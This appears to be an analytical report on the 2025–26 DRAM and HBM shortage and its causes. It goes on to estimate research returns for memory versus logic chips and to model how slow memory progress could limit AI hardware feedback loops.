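The shortage began with older products, DDR4 and LPDDR4. DRAM makers started to discontinue them in the first half of 2025, and the resulting price rises spread to all ordinary DRAM, according to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*. That autumn, cloud companies and AI developers began to commit money to data centres for 2026. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), written for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, reports that DRAM stocks fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to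 three weeks in early December.

The table shows TrendForce's estimates of revenue for the whole DRAM industry. Contract prices are those that large buyers negotiate with manufacturers.

| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change from previous quarter | Change in contract prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | +30.9% | – |
| Q4 2025 | $53.6 billion | +29.4% | – |
| Q1 2026 | $97 billion | +81% | +93 to 98% (ordinary DRAM) |
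| Q2 2026 | $154.7 billion | +59.5% | About +80% |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | +24.5% | About +40% |

The 2025 revenues come from TelecomLead's *Global DRAM Market Poised for Strong Price Surge in Late 2025* (2025) and I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. The 2026 revenues come from Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026) and *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), and from UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). The contract price changes for the second and third quarters come from IT之家.

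Nearly all of this growth came from prices. Counterpoint Research, another market research company, put revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at just under $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Counterpoint also reported that shipments grew by about 4%, but ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) makes clear that this is growth over a single quarter, so it can't be combined with the yearly change in revenue to calculate how much prices rose.

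Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Tracker January 2026* (2026) forecast that DRAM production would grow 24% in 2026. If shipments grew at that rate, a better estimate is that the average price rose about 3.8-fold in a year. The contract price of a 16 Gb DDR5 chip rose more, by 5.5-fold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

The average rose less partly because it includes HBM. GamesBeat (2026) reported that HBM prices fell in the year to the second quarter of 2026 because older HBM3E became cheaper and HBM4 arrived late. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter while total DRAM revenue grew 4.7-fold, so HBM's share of DRAM revenue must have fallen by more than half.

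Memory for ordinary computers became very expensive while the memory made for AI got cheaper, partly because AI data centres also need a lot of ordinary DRAM. Counterpoint estimates that they used to have four GPUs for every conventional processor and now have two, and each processor socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks has 1.5 TB of DRAM, nearly three times as much as before. Another reason is that HBM has a trade ratio of about three, so even modest HBM output takes many wafers away from ordinary memory.

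HBM3E had been four to five times as expensive as server DDR5, but TrendForce's *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026) reported that their prices were converging quickly and that by early 2026 some suppliers were shifting wafer capacity back to DDR5. A maker that can earn as much from DDR5 has little reason to accept a low price for HBM. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At that price, the memory for a GPU with 288 GB would cost $6,900 to $12,700. If the price of HBM doubled from its late-2025 level and nothing else changed, memory's share of component spending would rise from 63% to 77%.

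The shortage hit consumer electronics first. TechRadar reported that phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says in *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* that large cloud companies could afford the higher prices and got priority access to HBM. Laptop memory prices are therefore poor evidence of how many accelerators the shortage kept from being built. HBM was also scarce, since all three suppliers had essentially sold out, according to Epoch AI. Customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix, including the EUV machines.

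### New factories and price forecasts

With density growing slowly, large increases in DRAM output need new factories. A new memory factory costs $15 to 20 billion and typically takes several years to start production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Tracker Aug 2026* (2026) reports that the cleanrooms where manufacturers process wafers were already limiting output in August 2026.

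Micron is building two factories in Idaho, which should open in 2027 at the earliest. Burch says a large new SK hynix site will open in February 2027, but CSIS expects SK hynix's new factories to do little to ease the shortage before the end of that year. Counterpoint expects most of the industry's major new factories in 2028. Gray reports in *Korea's Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion* that in June 2026 SK, Samsung and the internet company Naver announced plans for chip factories and data centres worth $880 billion. Such plans cover many years, and companies can cancel them when prices fall.

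Forecasts of how long the shortage will last often come from companies that profit from it. SK hynix's chief executive said demand would still exceed supply in 2030. The Korean brokerage KB Securities expects supply in 2027 to be the tightest in history (Kim, 2026, *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*). In the same analysis, it called Samsung's and SK hynix's shares extremely undervalued. Those shares cost only about three times analysts' forecast of 2027 profit per share, which suggests that investors don't expect such profits to last.

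Forecasts of memory's share of data-centre budgets also differ. KB Securities expects memory to take up 40% of AI infrastructure investment in 2026 and 57% in 2027, up from 14% in 2025. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take up 47% of major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce expects that capital spending to grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027.

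TrendForce's figures imply that cloud companies would spend less on processors, buildings and power in 2027, when they were supposedly expanding fast. If capital spending was 100 in 2025, it would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027, but spending on everything except memory would fall from 105 in 2026 to 95 in 2027. KB Securities' figures imply instead that other spending would grow by about 15%. Either TrendForce's 68% figure for memory's share in 2027 is too high, or memory prices would slow the building of data centres.

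TrendForce became more cautious in the autumn. By December, long-term agreements with price caps covered nearly half of DRAM purchases, and makers of PCs and phones could hardly pay more. TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise by 10 to 15% in the last quarter of 2026. UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026) reports two TrendForce scenarios. In the base case, prices flatten in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. In the pessimistic case, they start to fall in the last quarter of 2027.

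### Packaging, logic wafers and power

Packaging stopped being the main bottleneck because TSMC expanded it quickly. According to outside estimates used by Epoch AI, TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging process, grew from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, almost a fivefold increase. Memory makers would need longer to expand DRAM capacity that much, because two years is barely enough to build and equip one factory.

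The sold-out suppliers and the offers to finance new lines are better evidence that HBM was scarce in 2025 than the fact that four designers took nearly all the world's supply. Almost nobody else uses HBM, so those designers would have taken most of it even in a glut. Their share also rose partly because US export controls shut out Chinese buyers, to whom Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone. The controls should have made HBM easier for American companies to get.

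AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that factories produced 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm for the chips of 2025. To double accelerator output, AI chip designers would have needed about one in seven of the wafers that other customers were using, mostly for phones, PCs and networking chips. They could probably have gotten those wafers by paying more. But without more HBM, they would have had to halve the memory on each accelerator.

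This advantage will shrink as AI chips use more of the wafers. If accelerator production doubled every year while the supply of advanced wafers and the number of wafers per chip stayed the same, AI's share of those wafers would go from 12% in 2025 to 48% in 2027. New accelerators such as Nvidia's Rubin are also moving to 3 nm, so they can use only part of the 3 to 5 nm supply. Epoch AI expects the logic supply to tighten for these reasons and the memory bottleneck to last through 2027, so both could limit AI chip production at the same time.

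Electric power limits how many accelerators companies can run, which affects how many they order. Burch estimates that a 10 GW data-centre complex would hold about 3 million Nvidia boards with two GPUs each, or 1.7 kW per GPU. A million more GPUs would therefore need about 1.7 GW. TrendForce names power shortages and stricter data-centre policy after the US midterm elections among the reasons demand could weaken in 2028. If companies can't get power for new data centres, the memory shortage could end without an increase in supply.

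Relieving the memory shortage would shift pressure to the other constraints. If Nvidia does switch to eight-layer HBM stacks to build 50% more GPUs from the same DRAM, it will need 50% more logic wafers and packaging, and its customers will need nearly as much extra power. IT之家 also relays an estimate that eight-layer HBM will cost 10 to 20% more per gigabit in 2027, because the cost of the base die is spread over fewer DRAM chips. Nvidia's willingness to consider this tradeoff is good evidence that memory limits its production more than logic or packaging does.

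### Why DRAM ran short

A shortage shows that supply didn't meet demand at the old price, but not why. Slow progress in density, a lack of new factories and the sellers' power over prices could each have caused or worsened the 2025–26 shortage, and each has different implications for the long run.

The price increase is a poor guide to how many bits the market was short, because buyers who need memory to finish an expensive product will pay a lot for it. Suppose a 1% price rise reduces the quantity demanded by only 0.2%. A 3.8-fold rise would then reduce demand by about 23%, so a supply shortfall of less than a quarter could have nearly quadrupled prices.

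Slower density growth could account for a gap of that size. If density still doubled every three years instead of growing by about 14% a year, makers would get 35% more bits from the same wafers after three years. But they would have planned for faster progress and probably built fewer factories, as they did in earlier decades, which also had shortages.

Slow density growth is also an unlikely trigger for the shortage, because density had been growing slowly for years before prices rose, including during a glut in early 2023. TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* reports that memory inventories then stood at 31 weeks.

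Flash memory's density has grown much faster than DRAM's, but that didn't prevent a severe shortage. Flash revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 400% higher than a year earlier on only 14% more bits, according to *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026). The average price per bit therefore rose about 4.4-fold, probably more than that of DRAM. The comparison is imperfect because part of the flash shortage may have spread from DRAM. The same companies make both types of memory, and Samsung moved some flash production to DRAM.

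The argument that the slump left the industry short of factories depends on how long they take to build. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI, puts this at two years or more, so a factory begun in early 2023 would have opened in 2025 or 2026, in time for the shortage. But memory makers had little reason to start one during a glut. CIGI says the industry remains wary of building too much. The factories due in 2027 and 2028 fit this account, since companies would have committed to them after the slump. This evidence doesn't show which factories the slump delayed or how much bigger the industry would otherwise be.

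Sellers' pricing explains the size of their profits better than it explains the shortage. TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026) projected in April that DRAM makers would earn $1.6 trillion in operating income on $2 trillion in revenue between 2026 and 2028, which would put prices at about five times full cost. TechInsights attributes the increase in its revenue forecast entirely to pricing power and says cost per bit is still falling, so higher manufacturing costs can't explain the price increase.

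Still, even small competing firms would charge high prices if they had no spare capacity. If the big producers were holding back output to raise prices, we would expect idle factories or growing inventories. But KB Securities put inventories at Samsung and SK hynix at less than ten days, and TrendForce called suppliers' inventories historically low. The producers have also announced large expansions.

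Market power may have mattered more in 2023 and 2024, when the companies were deciding whether to build, because new factories would have pushed down their own prices. If so, market power was part of the reason for the lack of factories. High prices have since attracted competition. TrendForce puts the combined revenue share of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron at 87% in the third quarter of 2026, down from more than 95% in 2024, while Counterpoint puts CXMT's share at 9%. CSIS reports that the three have argued against letting American companies buy Chinese memory.

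Buyers may have made the shortage worse, most plausibly through ordinary stockpiling. CIGI mentions reports of hoarding from Shenzhen to California. In October 2025 OpenAI was reported to be seeking 900,000 DRAM wafers a month from Samsung and SK hynix. Burch argues that this is more than three times what its planned data centres need, and suggests that OpenAI may want to keep memory scarce so that people can't run AI models on their own devices, but the evidence for this motive is weak. A South Korean presidential adviser described the 900,000 wafers as an order for 2029, and Samsung and SK hynix together could make only about 1.3 million a month in early 2026. Burch also compares a full year of deliveries with the needs of a single 10 GW complex, and OpenAI might build more than one.

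Mike Howard of TechInsights, in a talk abstract published by the industry association SEMI, leaves open whether the shortage is another temporary imbalance or the start of lasting scarcity. If a lack of factories caused it, prices should fall steeply once new ones open, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) already warns of overcapacity. But prices could also fall because companies stop building data centres, so a fall would be only partial evidence. Comparing the price of DRAM per bit in the next slump with its price in the 2023 slump would be a better test. If it has hardly fallen in the four or five years between them, that would support the view that density gains no longer make memory much cheaper, whatever caused the shortage.

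## What research spending shows about returns in memory and in logic

DRAM makers spend far more on research than they did ten years ago, yet DRAM density grows more slowly than it did in the 1980s and 1990s. Logic research has also become more expensive, so this alone doesn't show that research yields less in memory than in logic. Comparing the two requires an estimate of the returns parameter, r, for each.

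### The law of motion

Most estimates of r start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the law of motion:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as bits per square millimetre. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers. θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

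The exponent β describes how much harder progress gets as the technology advances. If β is 0.5 and density has quadrupled, the same amount of research produces only half the growth rate it did before. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress goes when more people work on it. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, that doubling raises the growth rate by only 41%, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work.

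Under steady growth, A and I each grow at a constant rate. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, and the increase in I^λ has to cancel the decrease in A^(−β) exactly. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

λ × (growth rate of I) = β × (growth rate of A)

and therefore

r = λ ÷ β = (growth rate of A) ÷ (growth rate of I)

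If research grows 7% a year and density grows 14%, r is 2, so each doubling of research brings two doublings of density.

Erdil and colleagues show that dividing the growth rates also works when growth is unsteady, provided research keeps rising and λ is fairly large. When λ is small, the estimate can be far off. Suppose λ and β are both 0.1, so the true r is 1, and density is growing 14% a year while research grows 8%. Density growth must eventually fall to 8%, but because β is small it falls very slowly. After ten years it is still above 13%, so dividing density growth by research growth over that decade gives about 1.7 instead of 1.

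Better methods estimate λ and β separately, but they need more data. The equation has three unknown constants, so an analyst needs the value of A on at least four dates, and more if the data are noisy. Even with long records, Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of research explained progress significantly better than assuming that research makes no difference (λ = 0). For DRAM, teardowns provide about seven nodes since 2014, with dates uncertain by a year or so.

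### Research on processors since 1971

The best-known estimate for chips, from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), is that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The number of researchers is calculated as the industry's research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a processor grew by about 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate at the end of that period as at the start.

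Transistor counts rose roughly a million-fold over those years, or 20 doublings, while research rose 18-fold, or just over 4 doublings. That makes r about 5, meaning that each doubling of research came with about five doublings of transistor counts. Output per researcher can still fall steeply when r is high, because in the law of motion progress gets harder as the technology improves whenever β is above zero.

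This result is not an estimate for logic alone. The research total covers both chip companies and equipment makers, and transistors per processor increased partly because processors got larger.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues question how well the 18-fold figure measures research on transistor density. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, they show how four adjustments could turn the increase into a decrease. Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors lowers the increase to 8-fold, a figure that Bloom and colleagues also report. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half of the remaining work served other products, such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves 4-fold. If the most talented engineers also moved to software, they argue, the average researcher might have a quarter as many ideas, and the increase disappears. Finally, they suppose that older,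 more bureaucratic companies make each researcher half as effective, which would put effective research at half its starting level.

Only the first adjustment rests on data about the companies' research, and Guzey and colleagues themselves think it extremely unlikely that the research needed per doubling stayed constant. In their September 2021 reply, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone believes that the effective number of researchers working on Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, was the same in 1975 and 2005. Their question is a good response to the claim that progress got no harder, but it doesn't establish how large r is. If research rose 8-fold, r is about 7, and if it rose 4-fold, r is 10.

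### A rough estimate for DRAM and logic

There appears to be no published estimate of r for DRAM or flash alone. Comparing research spending in company accounts with the density records can give a rough one for 2014 to 2024. TSMC can stand in for logic because it makes little else.

A research budget that only keeps up with salaries buys no extra research, so the table adjusts spending for pay. It assumes that researchers' pay rose 3% a year in every country, or 34% over the decade. DRAM density rose 3.2- to 4.3-fold, depending on how dense the best chips of 2014 were. Patel and colleagues' estimate of 30 to 40% growth every two years implies that logic density rose 3.7- to 5.4-fold.

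| Company | Research spending, 2014 | Research spending, 2024 | Increase after adjusting for pay | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | $1.37 billion | $3.43 billion | 1.9-fold | 1.9–2.3 |
| SK hynix | 1.41 trillion won | 4.95 trillion won | 2.6-fold | 1.2–1.5 |
| Samsung (whole company) | 15.3 trillion won | 35.0 trillion won | 1.7-fold | 2.2–2.7 |
| TSMC | NT$56.8 billion | NT$204.2 billion | 2.7-fold | 1.3–1.7 |

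SK hynix's research spending, for example, rose 2.6-fold, or 1.4 doublings. A 3.2-fold increase in density is 1.7 doublings, and 1.7 ÷ 1.4 gives an r of about 1.2.

Samsung's row is weak evidence because the company publishes research spending only for the whole group, which also makes phones, televisions and logic chips. Its chip division's spending may have grown at a different rate. The combined research spending of Micron and SK hynix, at a fixed exchange rate of 1,100 won to the dollar, rose 2.2-fold. This gives an r of 1.5 to 1.8, about the same as TSMC's and slightly higher if anything.

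Other reasonable assumptions move these numbers a lot. Each row of the next table changes one of them.

| Assumption | r for DRAM (Micron and SK hynix) | r for logic (TSMC) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.5–1.8 | 1.3–1.7 |
| Researchers' pay rose 2% a year | 1.3–1.6 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Researchers' pay rose 4% a year | 1.7–2.1 | 1.5–1.9 |
| DRAM density only doubled, as Patel and colleagues say | 0.9 | – |
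| Density of a whole processor that is 30% SRAM | – | 1.0 |
| ASML's research added to both | 1.3–1.6 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Output is bits or transistors per dollar | 0.6–1.0 | 0.6–1.0 |
| DRAM's share of the memory makers' research rose from 50% to 70% | 1.0–1.3 | – |
| DRAM's share fell from 70% to 50% | 2.5–3.1 | – |
| Intel's research added to TSMC's | – | 5.1–6.5 |

The assumption about pay hardly affects the comparison, because it raises or lowers both estimates together. The estimate of how much DRAM density grew matters more. If density only doubled over the decade, DRAM research clearly yielded less than research on logic cells. But teardowns make so small an increase unlikely, and logic loses much of its lead if the measure covers whole processors, which include SRAM that has been hard to shrink.

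The row for bits or transistors per dollar assumes that the cost of processing each square millimetre rose 7% a year in both industries, the average that Intel reported for 2002 to 2012. Equal cost growth is a guess. Under this assumption, rising costs cancel about half of the density gains, so both estimates of r fall to 1 or less. A lower r would matter because the hardware feedback loop can speed itself up only if returns are high enough.

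### Shared tools and shared budgets

Companies that make neither memory nor logic chips do much of the research behind both. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, raised its research spending from about €1.1 billion in 2014 to €4.3 billion in 2024. Counting all of it towards both kinds of chip, at $1.20 to the euro, brings the two estimates together. This overstates ASML's contribution to both, probably more so for memory, because ASML spent much of that budget on EUV machines, and DRAM makers have gained little density from them so far. Companies that make etching machines probably help memory more, because flash and DRAM depend on deep, narrow holes.

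Erdil and colleagues list this kind of spillover among the main problems in estimating r. Another is how broadly to define the research. Adding Intel's research budget to TSMC's raises the estimate for logic to more than 5, because Intel spent six times as much as TSMC in 2014 but increased its spending by only about 43% in ten years, to $16.5 billion. Including all of Intel's research is hard to defend because most of it probably went into designing processors and other products, but excluding all of it is also questionable because Intel developed its own manufacturing processes throughout the decade. In a fast-growing niche, a narrow measure of research usually grows faster than a broad one and gives a lower r. This is the main reason the estimate for TSMC differs from the one based on Bloom and colleagues' figures.

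Micron and SK hynix don't report how they divide their research spending between DRAM and flash. If the division stayed the same, it doesn't affect the estimate, which depends only on growth. If DRAM's share grew, the table overstates DRAM's returns, and a rise from 50% to 70% would be enough to put them below logic's. Such a shift is plausible in the last few years, when HBM became the most valuable product of both companies, but it can't be confirmed from the available figures.

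Part of the DRAM budget went into improvements that density doesn't measure. SK hynix's work on moulding compounds, vertical wires and cooling improved HBM without fitting more bits on a chip. The bandwidth of one HBM stack increased nearly tenfold between 2013 and 2023. Set against the same research budgets, that would put r at almost 3. Memory research may therefore have had decent returns, mostly in speed. The gains in density and bandwidth can't simply be added, because the companies spent the same money on both.

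### The jump in flash

An estimate of r can change greatly when engineers redesign the cell, as they did with flash. An analyst who measured only flat flash around 2013 would have found that more research brought almost no extra density. After the move to vertical flash, density grew 27% a year between 2018 and 2026. If research on flash grew as fast as the combined budget of Micron and SK hynix, about 8% a year after adjusting for pay, r would be about 3.

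Neither estimate would be a good guide to the next decade. The research that made vertical flash possible began years before the products appeared, so part of the gain came from earlier spending. Growth in flash density has also slowed since 2021.

Erdil and colleagues deal with a similar case in software. The chess program Stockfish improved gradually for years and then suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. To allow for this, they model progress as a random process that can include both gradual change and sudden jumps. Estimating such a model takes much more data than the handful of flash generations provides, and the estimate of r can change substantially depending on how the model treats noise.

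DRAM had no such jump in the period the table covers. If 3D DRAM arrives at a competitive cost, an r estimated from 2014 to 2024 data will be too low. If it doesn't, the estimate may be too high, because the industry will have used up the easier improvements to the existing cell.

### Low returns or little effort

Slow progress can mean that research yields little or that companies do little of it. The law of motion allows both. If research stays constant, A keeps improving but its growth rate falls year after year:

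1 ÷ (growth rate now) = 1 ÷ (growth rate at the start) + β × years

Suppose β is 0.5 and density is growing 14% a year when companies freeze their research budgets. Ten years later, density would be growing only 8% a year. Someone looking only at density might conclude that DRAM had reached a physical limit, although growth would have slowed less with larger budgets.

The simplest version of this explanation doesn't fit DRAM research budgets over the last decade. Micron and SK hynix's combined research spending, adjusted for pay, more than doubled, though research may have grown faster in earlier years. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* plots the industry's research spending, using inflation-adjusted data from Bloom and colleagues. Spending grew exponentially until about 2000, levelled off, and began to rise again around 2010. Growth in processor performance slowed a few years after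 spending did, from 52% a year between 1984 and 2003 to 23% after that and then 9%.

This order of events fits an explanation based on effort, but much of the slowdown in processors has a technical cause. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages, which let engineers raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. That scaling then broke down, and research spending alone would not have restored it. Soft Machines calculates that the research needed to double computing power rose by about 18% a year, and attributes the rise mainly to the difficulty of improving an already complicated technology.

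Low returns can also cause low effort. Companies stop paying for research when the improvement no longer covers its cost, as most chipmakers did at the most advanced logic nodes. Slow progress and flat budgets therefore don't show whether managers cut research first or gave up because it was failing. Similarly, Micron may have dropped 4F² cells because of physics, as the company says, or because it judged that a denser cell would earn too little in an industry with three large sellers.

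Slumps cut research budgets for reasons unrelated to the technology, but they are unlikely to help separate the two. SK hynix reduced its research spending from about 4.9 trillion won in 2022 to 4.2 trillion in 2023, while Micron's stayed at about $3.1 billion. With λ at 0.5, a 15% cut lasting one year would lower density growth that year from 14% to about 13%, which would be too small to detect given the uncertainty about when each node arrived. The effect would also be spread over several years, because a process takes years to develop, and by then the company may have restored the money.

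Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, dispute that research has become less productive. Using confidential census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they found that a firm's output had become more responsive to its research, and that the return on an extra dollar of research had doubled since the 1970s. They argue that managers would presumably have noticed if research productivity had fallen by 8 to 10% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimated for firms, yet American companies kept raising their research spending.

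Both findings could be true of memory. Ando and colleagues measure how research affects a firm's revenue, and conclude that new products now make rivals' technology obsolete faster. A DRAM maker that falls a node behind has higher costs than its competitors, so research can be very profitable for each company even while chip density improves slowly across the industry. But Ando and colleagues' data cover manufacturing as a whole, and revenue would be a poor measure of progress in memory, where prices can quadruple in a year without any change in the chips.

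Even a reliable estimate of r would not be enough to predict how much a larger budget would speed up DRAM in the next few years, because the immediate effect depends on λ. Doubling research would raise density growth from 14% to about 20% a year if λ is 0.5, but only to 16% if λ is 0.2. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier estimates, mostly from outside the chip industry, that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers. This makes it less likely that more spending would speed up DRAM much in the short term, though steady increases in research could still improve it over decades even if λ is low.

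### Compute per dollar

The usual estimate of r for computing hardware is about 5, meaning that operations per second per dollar double about five times for each doubling of research. We can infer little about memory from this, because a chip can perform more operations without reading its memory any faster, as happened over the 20 years that Gholami and colleagues tracked. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a forecast of how quickly AI could advance, uses compute per dollar to estimate that running the equivalent of a human brain would cost about $10 an hour. It assumes 10^15 operations per second for the brain and 10^14 for an Nvidia A100, which rents for $1 an hour. But an accelerator generating replies for one user may use less than 1% of its peak compute while it waits for memory. The cost of such work depends on the cost of memory bandwidth, and research that lowers the cost of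 bandwidth is only a small part of the research behind that estimate of r.

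## What growth models imply if memory improves more slowly than logic

Forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself usually treat computing hardware as a single technology with a single returns parameter, r. But AI hardware needs both logic and memory, so over decades the slower of the two may determine how fast both improve, which would make memory a binding constraint in the long run. Simple growth models show when this would happen and what could prevent it.

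### The chip-technology loop

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe one software and two hardware feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods and data. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips run more or better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research before chip research, because chip research needs physical experiments and know-how that specialists pass on in person.

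The table gives their estimates for each loop once AI does all the work. Effective compute accounts for both the operations that chips perform and how efficiently software uses them. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Loop | Chance that progress speeds up from this loop alone | Room before physical limits | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude | About 3 months to train a model |
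| Chip technology | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude | Months to bring technology into factories, many months to make the chips |
| Chip production | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude, with energy collected on Earth | Years to build factories |

They put the chance at about 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three. They call these estimates very rough and leave out obstacles such as regulation.

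Progress speeds up if r = λ ÷ β is above 1. If AI does the research and spending on hardware stays constant, the research input I in the law of motion grows in proportion to compute per dollar, A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), by the same three researchers, derives the 65% from the usual r of about 5 for operations per second per dollar. They call it a rough research note. The table lists their steps and repeats them with an r of 1.2, near the bottom of the range that company accounts suggest for DRAM density.

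| Step | Compute per dollar | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| All research inputs | 5 | 1.2 |
| Count only cognitive work, assumed to be 60% of inputs | 3 | 0.7 |
| Double it, because better chips also train more capable AI | 6 | 1.4 |
| Reduce it, because the easier ideas run out | 4 | 1.0 |

They allow for a further reduction in r because some experts think current chip technology is near its limits, but they still consider r comfortably above 1. For memory, this reduction brings r to about 1, where progress neither speeds up nor slows down. The reduction may be too large for memory, since the DRAM estimate already covers recent years. Without it, r for memory is 1.4.

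### Room measured in energy

The six orders of magnitude come from an energy calculation in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). It starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At that limit, one joule can erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought assumes ten erasures per 8-bit operation, which gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement in efficiency.

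Forethought estimates that the current kind of chip can improve only about 200-fold. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu give a range of 50- to 1,000-fold for CMOS, the standard transistor technology, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*.

The Landauer calculation covers arithmetic but not fetching data. A DRAM access uses about a hundred times as much energy as an access to on-chip memory, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. If a program uses half its energy on arithmetic and half on fetching data, making only the arithmetic 200 times as efficient would cut its total energy use by just under half. A million-fold improvement in arithmetic would save little more. Memory may also have a lot of room to improve, but the six orders of magnitude in the Landauer calculation aren't evidence of that.

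### A cost model with two parts

The simplest model of logic and memory assumes that every accelerator needs a set amount of memory for each unit of compute. Economists call inputs used in fixed proportions perfect complements. TechInsights' *The HBM race* applies the term to logic and memory because "each always needs the other", but two inputs can both be necessary without their proportions being fixed.

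With fixed proportions, the cost of a unit of hardware is the cost of its logic plus the cost of its memory. Suppose each starts at half the total, logic gets 20% cheaper every year and memory gets 5% cheaper. After t years the cost is

0.5 × 0.8^t + 0.5 × 0.95^t

times its starting value.

| Year | Cost (start = 100) | Memory's share | Fall in cost over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 12.5% |
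| 5 | 55 | 70% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 35 | 85% | 7.3% |
| 20 | 19 | 97% | 5.5% |

Logic keeps improving at the same rate, but it matters less each year because it makes up less of the total cost. By year 10, even making logic free would cut the total cost by only 15%. In the long run, the total cost falls 5% a year, the same rate as the cost of memory.

These rates are illustrative, and the result depends mostly on the gap between them.

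| Yearly fall in cost of logic / memory | Memory's share after ten years | Yearly fall in total cost, start | Yearly fall in total cost, after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 5% | 85% | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| 20% / 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 20% / 10% | 76% | 15% | 12.4% |
| 8% / 6% | 55% | 7% | 6.9% |

The last row is closest to what density measurements imply if processing costs rise 7% a year for both kinds of chip. With a gap that small, memory barely slows the total within a decade.

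The row in which memory stays at the same cost may fit HBM better. Ma and Patterson report that between 2023 and 2025 HBM became 1.35 times as expensive, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, while DDR4 got cheaper. They attribute HBM's increase to the difficulty of manufacturing and packaging taller stacks of denser chips, and they expect HBM and DDR4 to keep diverging despite the price surge of 2026. But two years of data from a market with three suppliers may reflect prices more than costs.

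A starting share of one half is also lower than memory's current share. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 memory made up 83% of spending on memory and logic combined, a share that the 20% / 5% model reaches after about nine years. If that share reflected cost, most of the slowdown in the model would already have happened. But it includes the memory makers' profits, so memory's share of cost is probably lower.

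### Research on both parts

The same model works for research if logic and memory each follow their own law of motion. If AI researchers split their time between the two in a constant proportion, doubling total research doubles the research on each. Compute per dollar then depends on how far each technology improves.

The table assumes an r of 5 for logic and starts again with half the cost in each part.

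| Doubling of research | Doublings of compute per dollar if memory's r is 1.2 | Doublings of compute per dollar if memory's r is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Second | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Third | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The combined r approaches the lower of the two values. After three doublings, logic is 2^15 (about 33,000) times as cheap, and almost all the remaining cost is memory. An analyst who measured r during the first doubling would get 1.6 (last column) and expect progress to speed up, but it would soon slow down.

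Moving more researchers into memory would speed up its progress only temporarily. Raising memory's share of researchers from half to 90% would increase the effort on memory by 80%. With an r of 0.7, memory would eventually be about 50% better than it would have been. But the share cannot exceed 100%, and once it stops rising, each doubling of total research would still bring only 0.7 doublings of memory.

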